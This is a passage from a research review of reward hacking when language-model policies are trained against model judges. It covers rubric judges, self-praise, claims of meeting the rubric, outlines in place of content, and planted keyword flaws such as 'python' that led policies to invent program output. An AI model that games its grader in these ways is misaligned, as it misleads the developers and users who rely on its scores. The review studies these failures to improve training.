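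Weighting the judges' votes to account for shared errors might recover some of what is lost, but the evidence is mixed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, weighting beat a simple majority vote on most benchmarks and neutralized two known exploit strings. In another, combining the judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study used the combined judges as a reward, and training a policy against a panel would reward it for exploiting mistakes the judges share.

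Liu and colleagues recommend more varied judges, adversarial training, and prompts that developers update as the policy changes. These suggestions are reasonable, but the team did not test them as rewards, and its attempts to patch the gold judge's prompt had failed. Somebody found the problem simply by reading roughly 100 answers and noticing that the policy had stopped doing what users asked.

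## Rubric judges in medicine and science

A rubric replaces the vague question of whether an answer is good with many small questions. Each should be easier to judge, and a reply that refuses to answer should fail nearly all of them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies this way at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and found that a weak judge gave credit for criteria the answers didn't meet. With a strong judge, the answers met more criteria but got worse in other ways.

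### How criteria become a score

Each prompt has its own rubric. The judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the weights determine the reward:

score = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. It also gives 5 points for listing three symptoms and 5 for advising the reader to see a doctor. An answer that gets credit only for the symptoms and the advice scores 10 out of 20, or 0.5.

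The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, as the judge, and another used gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold judge. These are natural runs, although the researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because it was fairly weak.

The independent check was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any difference in score comes from the choice of judge.

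Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts per field. On a measure that weighs "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, the panel members and gpt-oss-120b scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel members agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of criteria. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the models seem to agree with each other more than with the experts, as one would expect if model judges share errors. The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which nobody had optimized against a rubric judge.

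### Credit for criteria that were not met

Suppose the policy writes only that blood volume rises during pregnancy. That is true and on topic, but it doesn't state that plasma rises more than red cells. A judge that gives the 10 points anyway has misapplied the rubric, which is a judge failure.

On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, measured against the panel's majority vote. The figures for gpt-oss-120b were 4.8% and 5.5%. The paper calls these false-positive rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, including those on criteria that the answers met. The panel gave the untrained policy only about 25% of the medical points and 30% of the science points, so GPT-4o-mini accepted very roughly 14% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science.

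The researchers used 300 test prompts to compare checkpoints 25 training steps apart. For the criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, they calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak medical judge, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

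The share of newly granted points that the judge grants wrongly can rise even if the policy earns no more wrong points than before. If the judge newly grants 61 points correctly and 39 wrongly, the share is 39%. If the wrong points stay at 39 and the correct ones drop to 21, the share is 65%. The increase might therefore mean only that the policy was running out of real improvements.

The rewards are better evidence. The weak medical judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, while the panel's score for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. By the panel's scores, better answers can't explain the reward gained after step 250.

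The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. (Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but their table gives 19%.) By both measures the weak-judge policy still ended up better than it began, so its decline was far milder than the collapses onto empty answers. Each configuration had only one training run, but the divergence appeared in both fields and at all three policy sizes.

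### How the judges went wrong

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In another 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a claim without the reason the criterion also required. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or something merely close to the topic, as in the pregnancy example.

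The grading instructions told the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, but this did not prevent the exploit. Written instructions had also failed to stop other judges from accepting "Thought process:".

These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. The policy apparently learned to write answers that came close to meeting more criteria, and a lenient judge counted many near misses as hits. This looks very different from a collapse, in which the policy would settle on one string. The similarity between the two judges may partly come from the method, since GPT-5.4 had to describe every error in general terms without mentioning its content.

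### More criteria met, but worse answers

Suppose a policy lists twelve symptoms where the rubric asks for at least three, and two of the twelve are wrong. A careful judge will still mark the criterion as met, because the answer lists at least three symptoms. If no other criterion penalizes false statements or padding, the answer will get a perfect score. This is a failure of the rubric, since the judge applied it correctly.

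Mahmoud and colleagues looked for rubric failures in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three-model panel compared its answers with those of the untrained policy on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it rated the same answers without them.

The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

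| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics may be a cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. The next table gives the breakdown in percent.

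| Kind of criterion | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| List of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Style | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Correctness | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Something to avoid | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

The largest gain came from disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that when a score adds up criteria, a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as many points as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, and the reminder is much easier to write. Its experiments altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, and naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward considerably.

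After training, the policy's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters. As answers to the same prompt came to meet more of the criteria that reward content, they tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from the answers' greater length rather than from less careful writing.

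After training, the policy met the correctness criteria slightly more often, even though its rating for factual correctness fell. Perhaps a judge searches less carefully for errors when correctness is one item on a long checklist. Another possible reason is that the researchers told the judges that had no rubric to count specific false claims.

Those judges also had criteria. Their instructions defined conciseness and told them to mark answers down for padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. The 78.4% therefore partly reflects the researchers' view of a good answer, and judges without such guidance might have rated the longer answers higher. No doctors or patients compared the two policies. The drop in factual correctness is the part of the result that is hardest to attribute to taste.

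The preference for the untrained policy was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions. Excluding ties, the judges without rubrics favored it on 57% of those questions, compared with 82% of the original prompts. One reason may be that the trained policy's answers to the HealthBench questions grew by a factor of only 1.7. Mahmoud and colleagues relate the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which contain more penalties, but that is less likely because these judges never saw the rubrics and the policy was the same one, trained on the original rubrics.

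Replacing the weak training judge with the strong one reduced the drop in overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Whether a rubric failure is a judge exploit

One could object that rubric failures are not evidence about judges, because a flawless judge, or a doctor who followed the checklist literally, would have given the same reward. On this view, the developer asked for the wrong thing. *CARE* (2026) likewise describes the problem as a misspecified rubric that either contains a loophole or fails to cover a new kind of bad behavior.

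The objection is largely right. To apply it, a better judge can regrade the policy's answers with the same rubric. If the score drops, the policy was gaining from the first judge's mistakes. If the score holds and only a judge without the rubric rates the answers as worse, the rubric is at fault. By this test, the runs with GPT-4o-mini contain clear judge exploits, while the decline in the strong medical run is mostly a rubric failure. The strong judge still made some mistakes, but they can't explain why the panel preferred the trained policy when it used the rubrics.

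A better judge won't fix a rubric that omits something important. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training begins. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a judge score whether the answer is correct and whether every part of it is necessary, as well as how much of the rubric it covers.

It isn't always clear which of the two has failed, though. If an answer lists three symptoms and one is wrong, a literal reader would say it meets the criterion, but a sensible doctor might not. Three models that agree on the literal reading may be applying the rubric correctly, or they may all be interpreting it too literally.

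Rubric failures are some evidence that policies discover exploits on their own, because nobody taught the policy to triple the length of its answers or add disclaimers everywhere. It found these unintended ways to score well during training. They were fairly easy to find, though, because language models already write lists and disclaimers.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive models on every criterion is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

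gap = average of (log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. A gap of −0.5 means that a typical token is about 0.61 times as probable without the rubric. If training teaches the policy to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them, the gap moves toward zero.

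The answers written with the rubric were good and stayed good, which the comparison requires. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy's answers 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

In the runs with the weak judge, the gap moved toward zero until the middle of training, then stalled or widened again. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's own reward did not indicate when the panel's score peaked, since it was highest at or near the end of training. The researchers also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 between the gap and the panel's score, but these are weaker evidence than they appear because both quantities rise through much of a run.

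Choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, across the three policy sizes trained with the weak medical judge. Choosing by the training judge's reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The difference is small because the panel's score had mostly leveled off rather than fallen sharply.

The gap shows that a policy has stopped learning what the rubric requires, but not what the policy is doing instead or which criteria it is exploiting. It also doesn't detect failures of the rubric itself, because its standard for a good answer is an answer written to the rubric. In the strong medical run, the gap kept improving to the end, but the judges without rubrics still preferred the untrained policy.

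### Praise for the question and for the answer

Other teams training with rubrics have reported a cruder exploit, in which the policy's output includes claims to the judge about how good its answer is. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe an early case from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, where they were training Qwen3-30B-A3B on open-ended tasks such as creative writing with more than 10,000 rubrics. In the first stages of training, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without really improving.

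The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks. They then wrote an extra rubric to catch two of them:

- praise for the user's question at the start, such as "This is a great question"
- praise for the answer itself, such as a note that the response is well structured and comprehensive

Any answer with either feature scored zero. The rubric did not penalize a sentence like "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", because it praises the subject rather than the question.

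According to Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, the extra rubric ended the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and allowed longer runs. They don't report how often the praise appeared before or after they added the rubric, and no independent check measured how much reward the praise had earned. Their description of what they saw is believable, but it can't show how serious the problem was. The rubric also gives a zero score for only two named habits, so a policy could still find other ways to exploit the judge.

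Other teams also saw self-praise. Mahmoud and colleagues cite one whose policies fooled a rubric judge by writing artifacts and long self-evaluations, and that team also responded by adding criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues, who later deliberately added a reward for self-praise to study it, list several more reports of flattery, self-praise and padding.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements in *OPD Before RL*. They trained small Qwen2.5 policies on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge. One policy first learned from answers written by a larger model that could see the rubrics, then went through reinforcement learning. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the rubric or claiming to be correct or complete.

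One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The policy replied that the derivation was presented, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge failed by giving full marks to a reply that lacked the content the rubric required.

The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. This check isn't fully independent because the same model did the regrading, but a program also verified the quotations, and the derivations are plainly missing. The exploit had also begun to weaken the training signal. For 41.2% of the prompts, the rubric judge gave all eight sampled answers full marks, so GRPO could not use the rubric score to tell them apart.

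Nobody planted this exploit, but the policy may not have discovered it on its own. The teacher's instructions were to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that its answers still contained claims of compliance. The policy could have learned to make such claims from those answers, and reinforcement learning would then have amplified the behavior.

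A second policy, trained with the same judge and the same kind of rubrics, supports this suspicion. Before reinforcement learning, it had learned by writing its own answers while the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token, rather than by copying the teacher's finished answers. After reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge's weakness alone therefore did not determine what each policy learned.

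In a separate run, the researchers removed the instruction to maximize the score from the teacher's prompt. The policy trained on the teacher's new answers found a different exploit, writing outlines instead of explanations. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for such instructions flagged 42.6% of its answers. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

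The change of exploit again suggests that the teacher's answers mattered, but each prompt had only one run, so the change could be due to chance. Wang, Shi and colleagues don't report how many empty claims and outlines appeared in the teacher's answers, or in the policy's answers before reinforcement learning. Those counts would show how much of each behavior the policy had inherited.

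## Runs in which judge-based rewards stayed stable

Many developers have trained policies against model judges without reporting any exploit. Some of this evidence is strong. In one experiment, a policy that learned programming from a judge's predictions performed nearly as well as policies trained on the results of running the code. Other reports of stability are harder to trust, because a run can look stable if it ends early or if nobody checks the judge's scores against another measure.

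### What a stable run should show

A convincing stable run has an independent check throughout training, because the judge's reward tends to rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge. Its developers also state how long it lasted, since exploitation can start late. The tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues used gave accurate rewards for about 450 iterations before the policy exploited it. One stable run proves little, because five of the ten runs by Li and colleagues collapsed, although the runs differed only in random seed. Someone also has to read the outputs, because the refusals that Liu and colleagues discovered had earned high scores even from the much larger model they used as a check.

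*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simple measure that makes exploitation easier to see:

hacked share = wrong answers that the verifier accepts / all answers that it accepts

Suppose a judge accepts 60 of 100 answers, and 50 of those 60 are right. The hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, is 10/60, or 17%. Later in training the judge accepts 80 of 100, of which 55 are right, so the hacked share rises to 25/80, or 31%. The run looks healthy on a benchmark because accuracy has risen by five points, but 15 of the 20 additional accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also reports averages over five seeds and tests the final policies on prompts that it did not use to track training, but on only 32 of them.

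Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one. None of the judge-trained runs below fully meets this standard, but several meet enough of it to be informative.

### A policy judged by a copy of itself

Most of the other experiments relied on a reference answer as a safeguard, but in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) did not give their judge one. The judge was a frozen copy of the original policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and received only the question and the text between the policy's answer tags. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

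One of the researchers' tasks was Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, (7 × 3) − 2 works. A program can check any answer exactly, so the researchers had an independent check.

Simonds and colleagues tried four versions of the judge's prompt. At first the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every version. With three of them, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its real performance suffered. The researchers attribute these exploits to deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge's reward stayed close to the program's verdicts. The policy improved by about 20% over the baseline, about as much as a policy trained directly on the program's verdicts.

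This is an impressive result for a seven-billion-parameter model grading a copy of itself. However, the researchers had refined the prompt to reduce false positives, and they report no runs with other seeds, so the surviving prompt's success may have been partly luck. Countdown is also unusually easy to judge, since the judge only has to do some arithmetic and check which numbers the policy used.

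The researchers next moved to integrals, which a judge can check by differentiating the answer. On a set of simple integrals, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of right ones, but the policy kept improving. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training, but this isn't clear evidence of an exploit, because the checking program could not read some correct answers and counted the judge's approval of them as mistakes.

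In another run, the model also wrote its own practice problems. It scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, which was an 8% improvement over the original model. Simonds and colleagues point out that this beats GPT-4o's 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point difference means very little.

### How GPT-4o's resistance was measured

Simonds and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge a stronger policy, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model. The policy's score on the integration exam rose from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o itself solves only 42% of the exam, so it could evidently reward solutions that it could not have found.

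The paper describes GPT-4o as remarkably resistant to exploitation and much less sensitive to the wording of its prompt than the small judge. The main evidence is that the policy's real score kept rising. A program checked the answers during training, and the researchers graded the final ones by hand, which is a good independent check. But they give no false-positive rate for GPT-4o and don't say how many prompts they tried with it.

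The comparison with the small judge is also uneven. The clearest exploits of the small judge occurred on Countdown, whereas GPT-4o judged integrals written by a policy that could already solve half the exam and so had less to gain from cheating. The run ended because of GPT-4o's cost while the policy was still improving, so the policy might have found an exploit later. GPT-4o does accept some bad answers, as its record with "Thought process:" shows.

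### Rewards with random errors

Another argument for stability is that policies can learn from surprisingly inaccurate rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python programming problems. Each problem had three unit tests, which are small programs that run the policy's code and compare the result with the correct one. The reward was the share of tests the code passed.

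The researchers then added errors on purpose. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided at random whether to reverse every pass/fail test result for all 16 answers. The table shows the policy's average score on 90 other problems late in training, according to the correct tests.

| Chance of reversal | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.355 |

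Each score averages four to six seeds, which is better replication than in most of this literature, but the 95% confidence interval at 20% still runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The mathematics of GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each answer's advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, then:

average advantage = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

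With 20% reversals, the average update is 60% as strong as it should be but points in the right direction. With 50%, the correct and reversed updates cancel out. (The formula ignores clipping, and also a small penalty for answers without a code block, which the researchers never reversed.)

Reversing a whole group does fairly little harm, though. A judge is more likely to misjudge only some of the answers in a group, which changes their ranking. The policy's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of whole groups, to 0.864 when they reversed the results of 10% of individual answers, and to 0.854 when they reversed 10% of individual test results.

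In the experiment mentioned earlier, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards, yet their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, finished less than four points below one trained on correct rewards. That comparison is more informative than the policy's striking rise from its starting score of 4.82% on a set of 500 high-school mathematics problems. The starting score is suspiciously low, since Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, measured 60.2% for the base version of the same model on the same test. Much of the rise may therefore have come from learning to present answers in a form that the rule could read.

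### Why random errors are a poor guide to exploits

These experiments provide little evidence about whether a policy will exploit a judge, because random errors don't reward any particular wrong answer more than the others. The judge that accepted "Thought process:" did reward a particular wrong answer, and an average error rate on ordinary answers doesn't reveal such a weakness.

Another result from Plesner and colleagues shows that an error rate can be misleading. In one run, they gave the reward a false-positive rate of 50% and a false-negative rate of 5%, and the policy's best score was still 0.878. These errors again affected whole groups, so when a false positive occurred, every answer in the group usually got full marks. All the advantages were then zero, and the policy learned nothing from that problem.

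Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their random errors don't represent persistent blind spots in a judge. Neither they nor Lv and colleagues used a model as the judge in their noise experiments. The researchers altered the verdicts of tests and rules, so the policies had no weaknesses of a judge model to discover.

### The same programming task with real judges

Plesner and colleagues used model judges in two further runs. A language model read the policy's code and predicted whether it would pass each test, instead of running it. The researchers could still run the tests themselves, which gave them a nearly ideal independent check. They measured the judges' errors on the policies' own outputs throughout training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend.

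| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests (average of four runs) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The run with the larger judge is one of the best examples of stability. The policy started at 0.487 and finished 1.5 points below the average of the policies trained on real tests, a gap about as large as the normal variation between seeds. Its final score was barely below its best. The judge had no list of correct programs to compare with, but it did see the expected result of each test.

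With the smaller judge, the policy's real score peaked at step 39 and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi classify this run as a plateau, but the falling real score makes it a divergence by their own definitions. It looks very much like exploitation, but the judge's reward came from the training problems and the real score from other problems, so the two curves aren't directly comparable. The paper also doesn't describe the policy's outputs, so readers can't identify a pattern of exploitation in them.

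The smaller judge correctly recognized more than 90% of the passing tests, but its weakness was accepting failing ones. The paper's accuracy figures imply that roughly 20% to 40% of the results the judge marked as passes were failures. Random reversals at similar rates had harmed the same policy far less, which suggests that the pattern of the judge's errors mattered, although the two kinds of error rate aren't strictly comparable.

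Each judge had only one run, so the contrast between them could be partly luck. It agrees with another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy and judges that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before training. But high accuracy doesn't reliably make a judge safe, since fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' verifier more accurate overall and a policy then exploited it.

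### General-Reasoner

Ma and colleagues trained policies on questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects in which rule-based grading often misses correct answers. They built General-Verifier, the small reasoning judge that several other teams later tested, and used it to train four policies with 4 to 14 billion parameters. All four improved on all five of the paper's general benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter policy, for example, rose from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects.

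These runs lasted up to 700 steps on the Qwen2.5 models and up to 400 on the newer Qwen3 models. Huang and colleagues saw their own tuned verifier fail after about 200 steps on the same collection of questions, so these runs were long enough that a similar failure could have appeared. The average answer grew from about 700 tokens to about 1,000, so the policies were not collapsing into single-symbol answers.

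Several safeguards probably helped. Every question had a reference answer, and the researchers had removed questions that another model always or never solved. The judge saw only the short final answer, which a program extracted from the policy's solution. If the program found no final answer, the policy got a reward of −0.5. An accepted answer earned 1 minus a penalty:

penalty = 0.05 × (difference in length from the reference answer, up to 10)

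Under these rules, a bare "Thought process:" would lose half a point without reaching the judge. A long string of random characters could earn at most 0.5 if the judge accepted it. But a final answer of only "{" would lose very little if the reference was also short, so this known exploit remains available.

The extraction rule may also help explain why General-Verifier worked here but failed in all five runs by Li and colleagues. In those runs, the judge sometimes completed an unfinished solution and then approved it. Ma and colleagues' program would have penalized many unfinished solutions before they reached the judge. Ma and colleagues also trained much larger policies, which could explain the difference too.

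The researchers compared judges with rules by training Qwen3-4B with each for 120 steps. General-Verifier led to better scores than the rules on every benchmark, including 60.1% versus 58.1% on MMLU-Pro. The differences are small and come from one run with each type of reward. A run of 120 steps is also too short to rule out an exploit like the one Huang and colleagues saw later in training.

Ma and colleagues don't plot the judge's reward against an independent check, which is the main gap in the evidence. In their comparison, General-Verifier agreed with the larger model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 78.7% of 50,000 answers, while a rule agreed with Gemini on only 22.2%. But Gemini had already marked all of these answers as correct, so the comparison measures how often General-Verifier recognizes a right answer, not how often it accepts a wrong one.

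Outside evidence supports the claim that the policies really improved. *RLPR* (2025), which proposes a competing training method, lists General-Reasoner's scores as 55.4% on MMLU-Pro and 77.0% on the set of 500 mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues report 58.9% and 76.0% for their seven-billion-parameter policy. A policy that had learned mainly to fool its judge would not score this well on questions with fixed answers.

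Higher benchmark scores still don't prove that the judge's verdicts were accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on those 500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The effect mostly disappeared on newer problems and on models from other families. A Qwen model can therefore improve on a familiar benchmark even if it learns very little from the reward.

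### ByteDance's reasoning verifier

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report by the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a much larger reasoning model, with 200 billion parameters in total. ByteDance built two model judges for training on problems with known answers. Seed-Verifier compares an answer with the reference and outputs YES or NO. Seed-Thinking-Verifier first reasons about the comparison in writing.

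The developers state that policies may find loopholes in the simpler judge, Seed-Verifier, and that the detailed reasoning of Seed-Thinking-Verifier makes this harder. They compared the two on 456 human-labeled answers, chosen because Seed-Verifier handled them inconsistently. Seed-Verifier was right on 82.7% (about 79 mistakes) and Seed-Thinking-Verifier on 99.3% (about three).

This is a large improvement on difficult cases, but it doesn't measure resistance to exploits. A typical problem was whether 2^19 equals 524288, which is very different from whether "{" is an answer. The selection also favors the newer judge, because the older judge found every case hard. Written reasoning has not reliably protected other judges, including the one that Huang and colleagues tuned.

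ByteDance's other precautions may have mattered more:

- Programs, not models, checked the answers to coding problems and logic puzzles.
- The developers turned multiple-choice questions into questions that required a written answer, so that the policy couldn't guess.
- They changed some mathematics problems so that the answer was a whole number, which leaves a judge less room for a generous interpretation.
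- For creative writing and similar tasks, they dropped prompts on which an earlier model's reward had risen too much, because further optimization on them had narrowed the range of answers that the model tried.

The finished model scored 86.7% on the 2024 AIME, and people gave it 8% more positive feedback than DeepSeek-R1 on everyday tasks. These results make a serious collapse implausible. They can't show whether the policy learned smaller exploits during training, because they measure only the finished model, and many things besides the judge contributed to it.

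*Seed1.5-Thinking* also reports that two runs could differ by as much as 10 points, and that training was especially unstable for models that had not first learned from worked examples. Ma and colleagues trained that kind of model, although on shorter solutions, so their two-point advantage over the rule needs to be confirmed in repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

### Other recipes

*Cliff* (2026) trains policies on mathematics using a teacher model that judges the reasoning as well as the final answer. During training, the teacher agreed with an automatic answer checker on 85% to 90% of solutions. In the disagreements the paper describes, the teacher rejected solutions that the checker had accepted, often sensibly, because the answer was correct but the reasoning was faulty. A judge exploit would produce the opposite disagreement, with the teacher accepting solutions that the checker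 rejected. Counting those cases separately over the course of training would give much better evidence of stability than the overall agreement rate.

Checklist rewards break a request into specific requirements and have a judge score each one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) in which a checklist judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but produced better policies when used for training. This is encouraging, and it is another case where accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted training results. But the better policies may still have learned some exploits, as the medical policies trained with a weak rubric judge did.

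### Which runs get published

Nobody knows what share of judge-trained runs end in exploitation. Counting published cases won't answer the question, because developers who propose a training recipe usually write about the version that worked and may not mention failed runs that led them to change the judge's prompt. Simonds and colleagues were unusually open about this. If they had described only the fourth prompt, self-judging would have looked entirely safe on Countdown.

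Researchers who study exploitation have the opposite incentive. Some, including Mahmoud and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues, deliberately picked judges that were likely to fail. People who propose alternatives to judges also benefit from emphasizing judges' flaws. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists vulnerability to reward hacking among the reasons to avoid model-based verifiers, then presents a method that doesn't need one.

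Stable rewards are especially valuable evidence when the researchers had good reason to look for exploits and report them. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* claims only that its method matches or sometimes beats training with a verifier, so the verifier-trained policies in its comparison can't have collapsed. Huang and colleagues wrote about fragile verifiers, yet the rewards from their untuned verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's scores. The strong rubric judge used by Mahmoud and colleagues did not become more likely to give credit wrongly, and Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy prompts.

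Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained anything larger than 32 billion parameters. Both the stable runs and the collapses in these experiments may not carry over to the much larger policies that companies train.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, partly protects against selective reporting. Gupta and Joshi describe a preregistered study by Zhang (2026) in which the unit tests that supplied the reward accidentally accepted some wrong programs. The errors inflated the policy's training reward but did not change its accuracy on other tests, and the amount of wrongly rewarded output did not grow over 800 steps. Mistakes in unit tests may be harder to trigger than a language model's, but the same design would work for a model judge.

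## Experiments that plant a flaw in the reward

Policies sometimes exploit their judges in training runs where no one planted a flaw, but it is rarely clear from these runs why this happens in one and not another. Researchers can look for the reason by planting a flaw, training the same policy with and without it, and changing one property of the flaw at a time. These experiments can't show that ordinary judges have flaws a policy could find.

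### One keyword in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues trained policies on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program set the reward by comparing each answer with the correct total, so there was no judge model. In some runs they altered the program to give full reward to any answer that contained a chosen word. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four answers per problem.

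The table gives the accuracy of two policies, in percent, on 500 new problems.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct checker | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The policy learned to write a short program and then make up the program's output, although it could have earned full reward by adding "python" to a correct solution. For the sum above, one such answer gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. An update reinforces the whole answer, not just the word that triggered the reward, so the invented output became more likely along with "python".

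"Certainly" did less damage because it usually comes before an ordinary solution. Once nearly every answer contained the word and therefore got full reward, the advantages were zero and the policy stopped improving.

The same pattern appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter policy. It did not appear when the researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. That policy never wrote "python" during training, so it learned arithmetic about as well as with a correct checker.

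In one experiment, a policy also found a weakness that nobody had planted. Egashira and colleagues used a standard language-detection program to reject every answer written in English, including correct ones. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese. The OLMo policy found the unplanted weakness when it filled its answers with repetitive English words, which the program failed to recognize as English. However, this exploit fooled a simple program, not a judge model.

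### What separates a plateau from a collapse

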